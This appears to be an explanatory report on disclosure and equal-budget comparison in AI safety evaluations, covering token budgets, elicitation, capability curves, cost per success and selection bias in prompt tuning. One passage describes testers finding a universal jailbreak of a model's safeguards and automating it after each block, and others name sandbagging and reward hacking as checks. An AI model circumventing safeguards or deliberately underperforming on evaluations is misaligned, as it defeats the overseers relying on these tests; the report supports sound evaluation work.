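# Disclosure and Equal-Budget Comparison in AI Safety Evaluation Reports

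## What a safety evaluation report claims

A safety evaluation tests an AI system on a matter related to harm, whether that is what dangerous work the system can do, how it compares with another system, or how well its safeguards stop misuse. The evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or finding the error in a virology protocol, and scores the output. Developers publish the results in a model report, also known as a system card or model card, which usually comes out with the model. This type of document dates back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every released model carry a one-to-two-page record of its intended uses and measured performance. Reports on the most capable models now centre on safety testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*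 (2025), which compares three such reports, lists a model's ability to help people carry out cyberattacks or attacks with biological weapons as typical content.

Evaluation results matter because developers have tied decisions to them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that their shared components include capability thresholds, which it defines as levels at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both treat a model as high-risk if it could help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. Developers run evaluations partly to learn whether a new model has reached such a threshold.

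Outsiders can seldom check a reported result by repeating the test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, since the developer may have used private versions of the model, the tasks or the surrounding software. Readers have to rely on what the developer chose to publish, and the same score can mean very different things depending on how the developer got it.

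### How an evaluation runs

In a common kind of cyber evaluation, each task is a deliberately vulnerable program containing a hidden string of text, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the string. The evaluator first settles the evaluation protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as the full set of operational procedures: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score its output.

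A language model on its own only turns text into text. To attack a program, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and handles retries. The harness sends the model a task. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the loop continues until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit. One full run on one task is an attempt, or trial.

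The limit is the inference budget, the maximum resources a system may use while attempting a task. Evaluators set it in tokens (the short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, in which models read and write), or in turns, attempts, hours or money. These units are hard to convert into one another. To compare the budgets of several published tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had to estimate total tokens from limits that other evaluators had stated as output tokens, turn caps or clock time. Even when evaluators set the budget in tokens, they need to explain which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its intermediate reasoning, but exclude the tokens of any second model that grades the answers.

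Elicitation means drawing out a capability that a model has but may not show under default settings. An evaluator might reword ambiguous instructions, add a tool, raise the reasoning effort or train the model further on similar tasks. This happens before the reported run and has its own tuning budget, which is the number of configurations tried plus the labour and computing used to try them.

A score also needs a baseline, a result to compare it with. The baseline may come from another model, a simpler method, human experts, or people working without AI. A matched-budget baseline is one produced with the same resources as the system under test, measured in a stated unit.

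### Three kinds of claim

In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which advises the outside organisations that test its models. The playbook separates three claims that an evaluation can support and says that each needs its own set-up and evidence.

One claim is about capability under strong elicitation, meaning that a system can complete tasks of a certain type when the set-up draws out its strongest credible performance. The evaluator should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. The evaluator should also publish those choices and the tokens, money and time the runs used, and argue that the set-up is a fair proxy for the capability.

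A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluator failed to bring it out. This matters for safety because the conclusion a developer most often wants from a dangerous-capability test is that the model falls short of a threshold. To support that conclusion, the evaluator has to show that more effort would not have changed the result. One way to do so is with a capability curve, which plots performance against inference budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI advises evaluators to call the score a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on several well-known benchmarks keep rising well beyond the budgets evaluators typically allow.

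The playbook's comparative claim is that one system outperforms another under shared conditions. For this claim, the evaluator holds tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one harness for every system or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. The report should state these conditions, each system's cost or token efficiency, and the known limitations. OpenAI's example is METR's time-horizon measurements, which estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given reliability. METR uses one task suite and one scoring method with a few reusable harnesses, and when it changed its suite and software, it disclosed the changes and retested models.

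Testing models under equal conditions can still understate what one of them can do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber exercises when the harness uses compaction, a method of keeping the relevant context as a run grows. A shared harness without compaction would treat every model alike but miss some of GPT-5.5's capability. The International Network says that scoring criteria should always be the same across models, but that prompts and generation settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. An evaluator who gives each system its own optimised set-up can still publish the two scores side by side, but OpenAI asks for a label describing the result as a comparison of whole systems under strong elicitation.

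The remaining claim is that a model's safeguards, the filters, monitors and blocks that a developer places around it, withstand a defined attacker. The claim's meaning depends mostly on how that attacker is defined. The evidence has to cover the behaviour the safeguards should prevent, the exact safeguard configuration, the method of attack, any harness the attackers built, and their budget or effort. In testing GPT-5.5, experts at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats safeguards across many requests. They then built a custom harness that reapplied it automatically after each block. If the testers had only typed in awkward questions by hand, their results would have supported a claim about amateur attackers. OpenAI cautions that a test can also overstate the danger if it uses far more resources than the attacker in question would have.

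All three claims depend on the scores being sound. OpenAI wants evaluators to check for reward hacking (earning the point through a shortcut), contamination (the answers were in the training data or findable online), broken tasks, refusals, and sandbagging (strategically underperforming). The playbook does not settle how to test a model's propensities, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

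OpenAI has a stake in these recommendations because it is setting out how others should test its own products. It also suggests its own coding agent, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding systems. Codex is open-source, so anyone can inspect it, but a harness that one company develops alongside its own models may fit a rival's models less well. The threefold division is still credible, because public bodies with no model to sell ask for much the same thing. For example, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED tells evaluators to state the intent of a measurement and the contexts of use it covers before anything else.

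### What a score of 5% can mean

Suppose a model report contains the sentence "the model solved 5% of the cyber tasks", and there were 100 tasks. Whether this result is reassuring depends on which claim it is meant to support. As a capability result, it shows that the model can do at least five of these tasks. As a comparison, it is incomplete without a second result. If the figure came from a safeguard test, 5% would be the share of attacks that got through, which could be a failure if the harm were serious enough.

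What a 5% score means depends partly on the token limit. If the evaluator allowed 200,000 tokens per attempt and 80 of the 95 failures ended because the tokens ran out, the score mostly reflects where the evaluator stopped. If the limit was instead 50 million tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues report for one set of cyber tasks, and the model solved nothing new in the last 40 million, then 5% is probably close to the most this model can do with this harness. Even then, a cap on turns or a timeout can keep the score from rising with more tokens, and this can be mistaken for a limit of the model.

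The number of attempts can change the picture more drastically. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 5% on every task, ten attempts at each task solve about 40% of the tasks, and a hundred attempts solve more than 99%. But a model that always solves the same five tasks out of 100 and never solves the others also averages 5%, and extra attempts do not raise its score. Readers cannot tell these two models apart from the average alone. They also need to know how the evaluator counted successes. If a task counted as solved when any one of ten attempts worked, a 5% score could correspond to a success rate of only about 0.5% per attempt.

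If each attempt costs $20, one attempt on each of the 100 tasks costs $2,000. With five successes, the cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successes) is $400. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting this figure, because a low success rate may still matter in practice if an attacker can afford to keep trying. This reasoning applies best when the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, as is often true in cyber tasks, and when failed attempts do not alert the defender. ISED makes a related distinction between measuring a single trial and measuring what happens when users ask the same question in hundreds of different ways, as people do when they try to break a safeguard.

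If the evaluator never tested the prompt, the model may have misread the instructions or submitted its answers in the wrong format, making the 5% score too low. Refining the prompt on the same 100 tasks can inflate the score, because the set-up may come to fit the quirks of those tasks. The International Network calls tuning on the reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping two to five items for exploration, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and reporting only on the remaining 20–30%. Reporting on fewer tasks makes the estimate less precise. Five successes in 100 tasks give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11% (by the Wilson method), while one success in 20 tasks, which is also 5%, gives an interval of about 1% to 24%.

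Suppose the model refused 60 of 100 tasks on safety grounds, tried the other 40 and solved five. It solved 12.5% of the tasks it tried, but the evaluator has no measurement for the 60 it refused, so the share of all tasks it could have solved lies anywhere between 5% and 65%. The low overall score fairly describes ordinary use with safeguards on. It is almost no evidence that the model lacks cyber skill, since someone may find a way around the refusals. Evaluators usually address this by testing a version without safeguards, but that remedy is imperfect. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model card in which the safeguarded version scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, and they suggest that the training that removes refusals may also have degraded performance.

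None of this shows whether 5% is a high score. The International Network gives this as a reason to have baselines, which show whether a score of, say, 10% is strong or poor. If specialists given a full day per task solve 4%, a model that scores 5% is at expert level on an extremely hard test. If students solve 90%, the model is weak. If the previous model scored 0%, the new one may have crossed an important capability threshold, or it may have had fifty times as many tokens. Only a matched-budget baseline would distinguish these explanations.

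### Disclosure and rigour

Disclosure is what a developer or evaluator publishes about a test, and rigour is how well they carried it out. A report can describe a poorly run test in full, or disclose little about a rigorous one.

Suppose a developer publishes every detail of the 5% result: one attempt per task, a limit of 200,000 tokens, a stock prompt that nobody adjusted, safeguards on, 60 refusals, and no baseline. The disclosure is complete, but the test is poor, and an informed reader can see at once that the score is weak evidence about whether the model is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, to grade the reporting separately from the quality of the evaluations. They state that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as outside reviewers get the information they need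 to find the flaws. For the same reason, they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

Another developer might spend six weeks on elicitation, remove the safeguards, run ten attempts per task on held-out items with a large budget, recruit experts for a baseline, and then publish only the one sentence. The test was good, but readers can't distinguish it from a careless test that took an afternoon and produced the same number. STREAM creates a milder version of this problem by counting only information inside the model report. If a benchmark's own paper reports how human experts scored, a developer who leaves those figures out of the model report fails the criterion, however good the baseline was.

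Disclosure may also improve rigour over time. McCaslin and colleagues expect detailed reports to help through peer review and by letting organisations learn from one another's methods. They point to medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines set out how researchers should report clinical trials. The comparison with medicine is an argument from analogy, and they concede that not every lesson from older fields will apply.

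Where publishing details of an evaluation could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer show them only to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the model report as evidence of rigour. The public then has to rely on that body's judgement of the withheld details.

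## How the inference budget changes a score

An evaluator can raise a model's score without changing the model by giving it a larger inference budget for each task. The extra budget can go into one longer attempt or several separate ones, and the two approaches don't always help with the same tasks.

A longer attempt gives the model time to recover from mistakes. In a cyber task it can read an error message, give up on an exploit that doesn't work and look for another weakness. Until recently the extra time made little difference. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026, many earlier models plateaued quickly because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches.

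Long runs usually also depend on compaction, because they produce far more text than a model can take in at once (its context window). In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the smallest window held 200,000 tokens. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary that the model wrote. Budgets reach tens of millions of tokens because evaluators count everything the model reads, including the history it reads again at every turn. A model with 100,000 tokens of history reads 10 million tokens in 100 turns.

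Starting over helps for a different reason, which is that a new attempt doesn't build on the mistakes of the last one. The earlier formula for at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* is the same for each. When tasks differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average success rate overstates the gain from more attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts overall. If *p* is 10% on every task, ten attempts per task solve about 65% of the tasks. If *p* is 20% on half of the tasks and zero on the other half, ten attempts per task solve about 45%, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

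Grading errors accumulate in the same way. One AI grader that McFadyen and colleagues checked accepted about 0.05% of wrong answers. At that rate, a set of ten independent wrong answers has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one that the grader accepts, and a set of a hundred has about a 4.9% chance.

### The AISI and Irregular study

AISI carried out the March 2026 study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each organisation ran a subset of its private cyber tasks on frontier models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far above the usual limits. AISI gave the models a compaction tool, and Irregular used a similar approach.

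Success rates kept rising as the budget grew, especially for the newer models. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, a generous limit by the field's standards, would have recorded these tasks as failures.

The gains were roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so a logarithmic gain would add about 5.4 points per doubling. The model would then score about 17.5% at 10 million tokens, and three evaluators who tested it at 2, 10 and 50 million could report 5%, 17.5% and 30% without any of them making an error. AISI notes that a difference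 this large could move a model across a capability threshold.

Later gains take many more tokens. By the same arithmetic, getting from 30% to 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or about 660 million tokens per attempt. A straight line of this kind can hold only over a middle range, because it reaches zero at about 1 million tokens and eventually passes 100% at larger budgets.

AISI lists several limitations. All the tasks were cyber tasks, and AISI cites METR results suggesting that scaling at high token budgets may not hold for all software engineering. The study could not precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's, although models with the same type of harness did differ in how well they used long runs. The samples were big enough to show that scores rise with budget but too small to establish the true success rates. The late solves deserve particular caution. McFadyen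 and colleagues report that AISI's suite has 71 tasks, so 8% is about six tasks, some of which a model may have solved only once.

Evaluators often get the score at 2 million tokens from what longer runs had achieved by that point. METR (2026), a review of capability metrics, points out that this matches a real 2-million-token test only if the agent works the same way whatever its limit. An agent that knows its budget might plan differently for a small one, as a person would with a day to finish a job instead of a week. If so, the curve of score against budget is too low at small budgets and too steep overall. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

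### Results outside cyber

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in other fields. Their June 2026 study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark includes all 12 models. They ran six models on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and academic knowledge, and added results that AISI had collected on two cyber benchmarks. They applied the same three interventions throughout the main suite: larger token budgets, compaction, and permission to submit again after a first answer. Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and another five with feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned.

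The table compares each benchmark's typical published budget with the largest budget in the study. Gains are averages across models. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because the budget increase varies widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Field | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
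|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | Clinical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

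McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little headroom beyond typical budgets. That fits SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget barely raised the score. But TerminalBench's gain is small mostly because its budget rose by only 37%, and that increase was productive for its size. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* sounds much more optimistic about the same benchmarks because it uses a different starting point. It reports that performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Anyone quoting a gain from extra budget needs to give both the starting and final budgets.

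The FrontierMath gain is the least certain of the large gains. The subset had only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than eight points, and McFadyen and colleagues report the gain as 11.7 ± 11.0.

Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench. All six models stopped improving within the typical 16,000 tokens, and the remaining 10 million or so added about a third of a point. Yet letting models resubmit raised the share of attempts that reached a set quality mark by 14 points. These results are compatible because the useful resubmissions came early. Models made 90% of the gain within three answers, then mostly repeated themselves. The size of the gain also depends on crediting each attempt with its best answer, which is generous because a user with no answer key would not know which one to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most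 benchmarks and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points with feedback from the harness on whether an answer was correct, and 9 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether an exploit worked. It is less realistic for open-ended expert questions, where nothing in the environment confirms a correct answer.

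McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total budget the same and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) and HealthBench (78% against 50%). On FrontierMath they scored slightly higher (65% against 63%), and only once the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens. Below that, a tenth of the budget was too little to make progress on a hard problem. "Ten million tokens per task" therefore doesn't fully describe a budget unless the evaluator also gives the number of attempts that shared it.

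### Rising curves and long tasks

On a capability curve like those McFadyen and colleagues draw, an attempt that solves a task at 3 million tokens also counts as a success at every larger budget, so the curve can level off but can't fall. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, some of the failed attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do with that harness.

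To decide whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope between half the maximum budget and the full budget. They call growth weak if it is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this test, all ten models on AISI's 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million.

AISI extended the evidence to 100 million tokens with its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to steal data from a simulated company. OpenAI reports that raising AISI's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI gives no starting score and doesn't say whether the 59% is relative or in percentage points. For three of the models, AISI also averaged only five runs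 up to 100 million tokens, compared with 15 up to 10 million. AISI nevertheless expected performance on its evaluations to keep improving with more compute.

A flat curve also needs interpretation. Two of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on The Last Ones had levelled off by the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of it. Reporting only that performance had plateaued would not distinguish these two cases.

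Token limits affect long tasks more than short ones. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one, and compared this with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens. AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would therefore not affect short tasks, but it would stop the agent before it could finish many of the long ones. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

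The trend is loose, and AISI's description of it is hard to reconcile with its own rough guide. AISI reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens rise with human time at that rate, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the guide's increase from thousands of tokens to millions suggests closer to a thousandfold. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, and AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming.

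The token cut-off has a large effect on results expressed as task length. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time at around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and around 4 hours with 50 million. This bias is a problem for dangerous-capability tests because the long tasks tend to be the ones that resemble a complete attack.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model's token use may grow. The model may be spending more tokens on each piece of work, or it may now be completing bigger pieces of work. Only the first makes the model more expensive relative to the person who would otherwise do the job. A very high token count on a 20-hour task therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is using tokens wastefully.

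### Cost per success

Irregular proposed cost per success as a way to judge whether an attack would be worth attempting, which a lower bound on capability doesn't show. If attempts are independent, cost per success equals the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success, a measure METR traces to 2025 work by Erol and colleagues.

Cost per success can fall and then rise as the budget grows. Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million and a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task:

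- With a limit of 2 million tokens, one attempt succeeds. The attempts cost about $40 in total, so the cost per success is $40.
- With a limit of 10 million, ten succeed. The 90 failures cost $2 each and the successes, which stop early, average $1. The total is $190, or $19 per success.
- With a limit of 50 million, 15 succeed. The 85 failures now cost $10 each, and the total is about $880, or $59 per success.

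At the lowest limit, nearly all the money goes on attempts that stop too soon. At the highest, most of it goes on attempts in which the model has made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve. The five extra successes between 10 million and 50 million tokens cost about $138 each. Raising the limit lowers the average cost per success only while each additional success costs less than the current average. AISI and Irregular found this dip in average cost in their data on difficult tasks.

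AISI suggests that evaluators look for the low point of the curve to estimate capability without overspending. This works for estimating the cost of an attack, but it can mislead an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do. In the example above, the low point is at a limit of 10 million tokens, which misses a third of the successes. The gap is wider in AISI's own illustration, where the model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, each success would take 40 million tokens at the lower limit and about 167 million at the higher one. Those shorter attempts save an attacker tokens only if failures are due to luck, so that trying again can work. If the 5% consists of the same few easy tasks every time, an attacker who wants to do one of the harder tasks needs the longer run.

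METR adds that the cost should include everything an attempt uses, such as the cost of running experiments, as well as the model's tokens.

### What large budgets cost the evaluator

AISI's figures suggest that single runs are cheap, which weakens the objection that few evaluators can afford 50 million tokens per attempt. At that limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. However, McFadyen and colleagues list a $60 cost limit for the AISI evaluation, which would have stopped any more expensive run. They list a limit of about $80 for runs on The Last Ones, or $4 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need.

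The cost of an evaluation grows with the number of tasks and attempts. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 for one model, and ten attempts cost $7,100. An evaluator who tests the model with and without safeguards, in two different harnesses, needs four sets of ten attempts per task, which cost $28,400. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs, which raises the cost further. If gains are logarithmic, each further gain of the same size also requires another doubling of the token limit. A company that trains frontier models can manage these costs, but they could limit which tests a small outside group runs if it wants to test every major release.

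Evaluators can have a good reason to keep a lower limit even when they have money for a higher one. METR notes that a limit can stop a benchmark from saturating, which happens when models solve so many tasks that their scores no longer distinguish them. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in some of its cyber measurements because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate the length of task a model could manage. A cap chosen for this purpose can help rank models, but the resulting scores are poor evidence of the most that any model can do.

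### Choosing a budget and predicting beyond it

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped growing with more compute. An evaluator could then use the smallest budget that gives a trustworthy answer. But confirming that reach has stopped growing requires some runs beyond that point, and AISI hasn't yet found that point on its own cyber tasks.

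The right budget also changes with the model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, so a limit set for last year's models may be too low for this year's. The blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, by joelbkr, offers a fallback for readers who care about cost, which is to keep spending until performance plateaus or the AI has cost more than a person would for the same task. This rule always gives a stopping point, but it suits questions about economic value better than questions about attacks, since an attacker may have no skilled person to hire.

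If runs with small budgets could predict the results of runs with large budgets, much of the problem would go away. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked for a way to do this in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by studying individual tasks instead of the overall score. Successful runs on a given task tend to need a similar number of tokens on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until the budget nears the amount the task requires and then climbing quickly. Tasks differ in how much they require, and adding their curves together gives the smooth, roughly straight line in the overall score. This also explains why many short attempts can't always replace a long one. If a task nearly always takes around 10 million tokens, a hundred attempts of 1 million each will probably all fail.

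Using this model of how runs unfold, Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens, while the full evaluation, with five runs on each of 107 tasks at up to 50 million tokens, can use almost 27 billion. However, new models solve tasks that earlier models never solved, and Jorgensen and colleagues found these hard to predict from limited data and older models. Short runs can help an evaluator detect that a new model is stronger than the last one, but the evaluator still needs the long runs to find out whether it can complete a task that no model has completed before, which matters for safety.

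## Tuning and training effort behind a result

The inference budget covers only what a system uses during the test. Developers and evaluators also put effort into a result before the reported run. They can search for better prompts and settings without changing the model. They can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to bring out a capability it doesn't otherwise show. They can also put more effort into the initial training of the model or of the safety method under test.

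A report should account for these budgets separately because they mislead readers in different ways. A long search can produce a high score by luck. Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill it didn't have. Unequal training can make a safety method look effective when the real difference is that one model learned more than the other.

### Searching over prompts and settings

An evaluator who combines four prompts, three levels of reasoning effort and four sets of tools has 48 elicitation configurations to compare. If the evaluator runs them all and publishes the highest score, that score will probably be too high.

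A configuration's measured score is its true quality, meaning its average over an unlimited supply of similar tasks, plus luck on the particular run. Picking the highest score favours configurations that were lucky as well as those that are good, so the winner's published score includes luck that is positive on average. If the evaluator tests the winner again on new tasks, its luck is zero on average, so the score tends to fall.

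Suppose two methods are equally good, and each produces normally distributed scores with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Chance alone can produce this much spread, because a model with a 30% chance of solving each of 500 tasks has a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2 points. The evaluator runs method B once, with an expected score of 30%, but runs method A 50 times and publishes the best result. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so A's expected published score is about 34.5%, which makes A look 4.5 points better than B. B's single run will beat A's best only about one time in 51.

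Most of this advantage comes from the early trials. The best of ten is already about 3.1 points above the mean, and going from 50 trials to 100 adds only half a point. An evaluation described as "we tried a few prompts" can therefore be substantially biased.

How much of the 4.5-point gain carries over to new tasks depends on why the scores vary. If all 50 configurations are equally good, the whole gain is luck and will disappear. If the scores vary only because some configurations are better than others, a user who adopts the winner will get the full gain, but the evaluator should credit it to the search, which would have helped B just as much. If luck accounts for half of the variance, the winner keeps about 2.25 points on new tasks.

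In a dangerous-capability test, selection bias overstates the danger, and a developer may add safeguards it didn't need. Too little tuning is more worrying there because it understates the danger. In a safeguard test, selection bias is the worrying error, because a developer who tries 50 filter settings against the same attacks and publishes the best one will make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

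### Expected-maximum reporting

Researchers in natural language processing faced this problem before safety evaluations of large language models existed. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that researchers publish the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number they ran. In their experiments, a trial meant training a model with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, and scoring it on validation data. Validation data is held back from training and used to choose between versions of a model.

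Let *V* be the score of one random trial. The best of *n* independent trials is no higher than *v* only if all *n* of them are no higher than *v*, which has probability P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n*. The probability that the best score is exactly *v* is the difference between two such terms, and so

expected best of *n* = Σ *v* × [P(*V* ≤ *v*)^*n* − P(*V* < *v*)^*n*],

where the sum runs over all possible scores. Researchers estimate the probabilities from trials they have already run, so the curve needs no extra computing. If three trials score 20, 30 and 40, the formula gives 30 for one trial, 34.4 for two and 36.7 for three.

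The last figure, 36.7, is below the 40 that the researchers observed. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a reply to Dodge and colleagues, defines the target as the expected highest value in a sample of *n* independent draws. By that definition, the observed best of three trials is already an unbiased estimate for *n* = 3, so the formula's estimates are too low on average. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once, which sometimes leaves out the best one. The error matters most when *n* is close to the number of trials run.

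Dodge and colleagues showed that the preferred method can change with the budget. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network had the higher expected score for larger budgets. In another comparison, the best way to represent words for a classifier was a fixed set of word vectors when researchers had less than two hours, the frozen output of the language model ELMo when they had between six hours and a day, and a fine-tuned ELMo when they had ten days.

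"Show Your Work" (Dodge et al., 2019) estimated tuning budgets that earlier papers had not reported. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected best score matched the original result only after 55 trials, which took about 18 days on one GPU. Such omissions were common. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a major 2018 conference, 74% gave at least some of the settings of their best model, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

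An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee an equal budget. In the sentiment experiment, one trial took 39 seconds for the neural network and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, so 50 trials took about 33 minutes for the network and 78 seconds for the regression. Equal computing time doesn't account for past experience either. Researchers have already learned which settings suit popular methods, and Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no way to measure how much this helps. A comparison with unequal budgets can still support a conclusion if the method with less tuning wins, because giving it more tuning wouldn't change the result. If the other method wins, its advantage could come from the method, the extra tuning or both.

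The formula has limited use for language-model evaluations because it assumes random, independent trials, whereas an evaluator who reads failed attempts and rewrites the prompt bases each trial on earlier ones. This kind of manual search may find good settings, but Dodge and colleagues rate it as the least reproducible form of search. The evaluator can still disclose most of the items on their checklist, including the number of trials, the range of settings, the method of choosing them, the criterion for picking the winner and the spread of scores. For prompt work, the list should also include the hours of skilled labour, since they may cost more than the computing.

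### How often a tuned winner misleads

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied selection bias, which they call the winner's curse, in modern language models. They tested 11 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two automatic tuners, random search and DSPy, used 100 questions to look for better configurations, such as instructions and worked examples. The tuners had four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens.

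Each random search produced a shortlist of ten candidates, and each DSPy search produced a shortlist of six. The researchers then scored the shortlist on a separate pool of 1,251 mathematics questions or 1,101 law questions. They checked whether tuning had improved on the untuned default in each of the 176 combinations of model, subject, tuner and budget.

They compared several ways of reporting the tuned score. The simplest takes the highest score on the whole pool. Another picks a winner on one part of the pool and scores it on the rest, either once or averaged over ten random splits. The researchers' own method, SIREN, also uses ten splits but gives every candidate some weight instead of picking one. The table shows how often each method got the comparison between tuned and default wrong, counting exact ties as errors.

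| Reporting method | Wrong verdicts out of 176, against a common reference | Wrong verdicts out of 176, against the method's own target |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the whole pool | 67 | 11 |
| Winner from one split | 55 | 50 |
| Winners from ten splits | 41 | 28 |
| SIREN | 9 | 11 |

Measured against the common reference, reporting the highest score gives the wrong verdict in 38% of cases. Random search accounts for 52 of the 67 errors and DSPy for 15. But the reference is calculated for a user who deploys candidates by SIREN's rule, which picks one at random with slightly better odds for high scorers. At the setting used in the main experiments, a candidate that scored 5 points more than nine equal rivals would be picked about 10.5% of the time instead of 10%. The reference is therefore close to the average score of the shortlist, whereas someone who tunes a prompt will normally deploy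 the best candidate. Much of the 38% comes from this difference in deployment rules.

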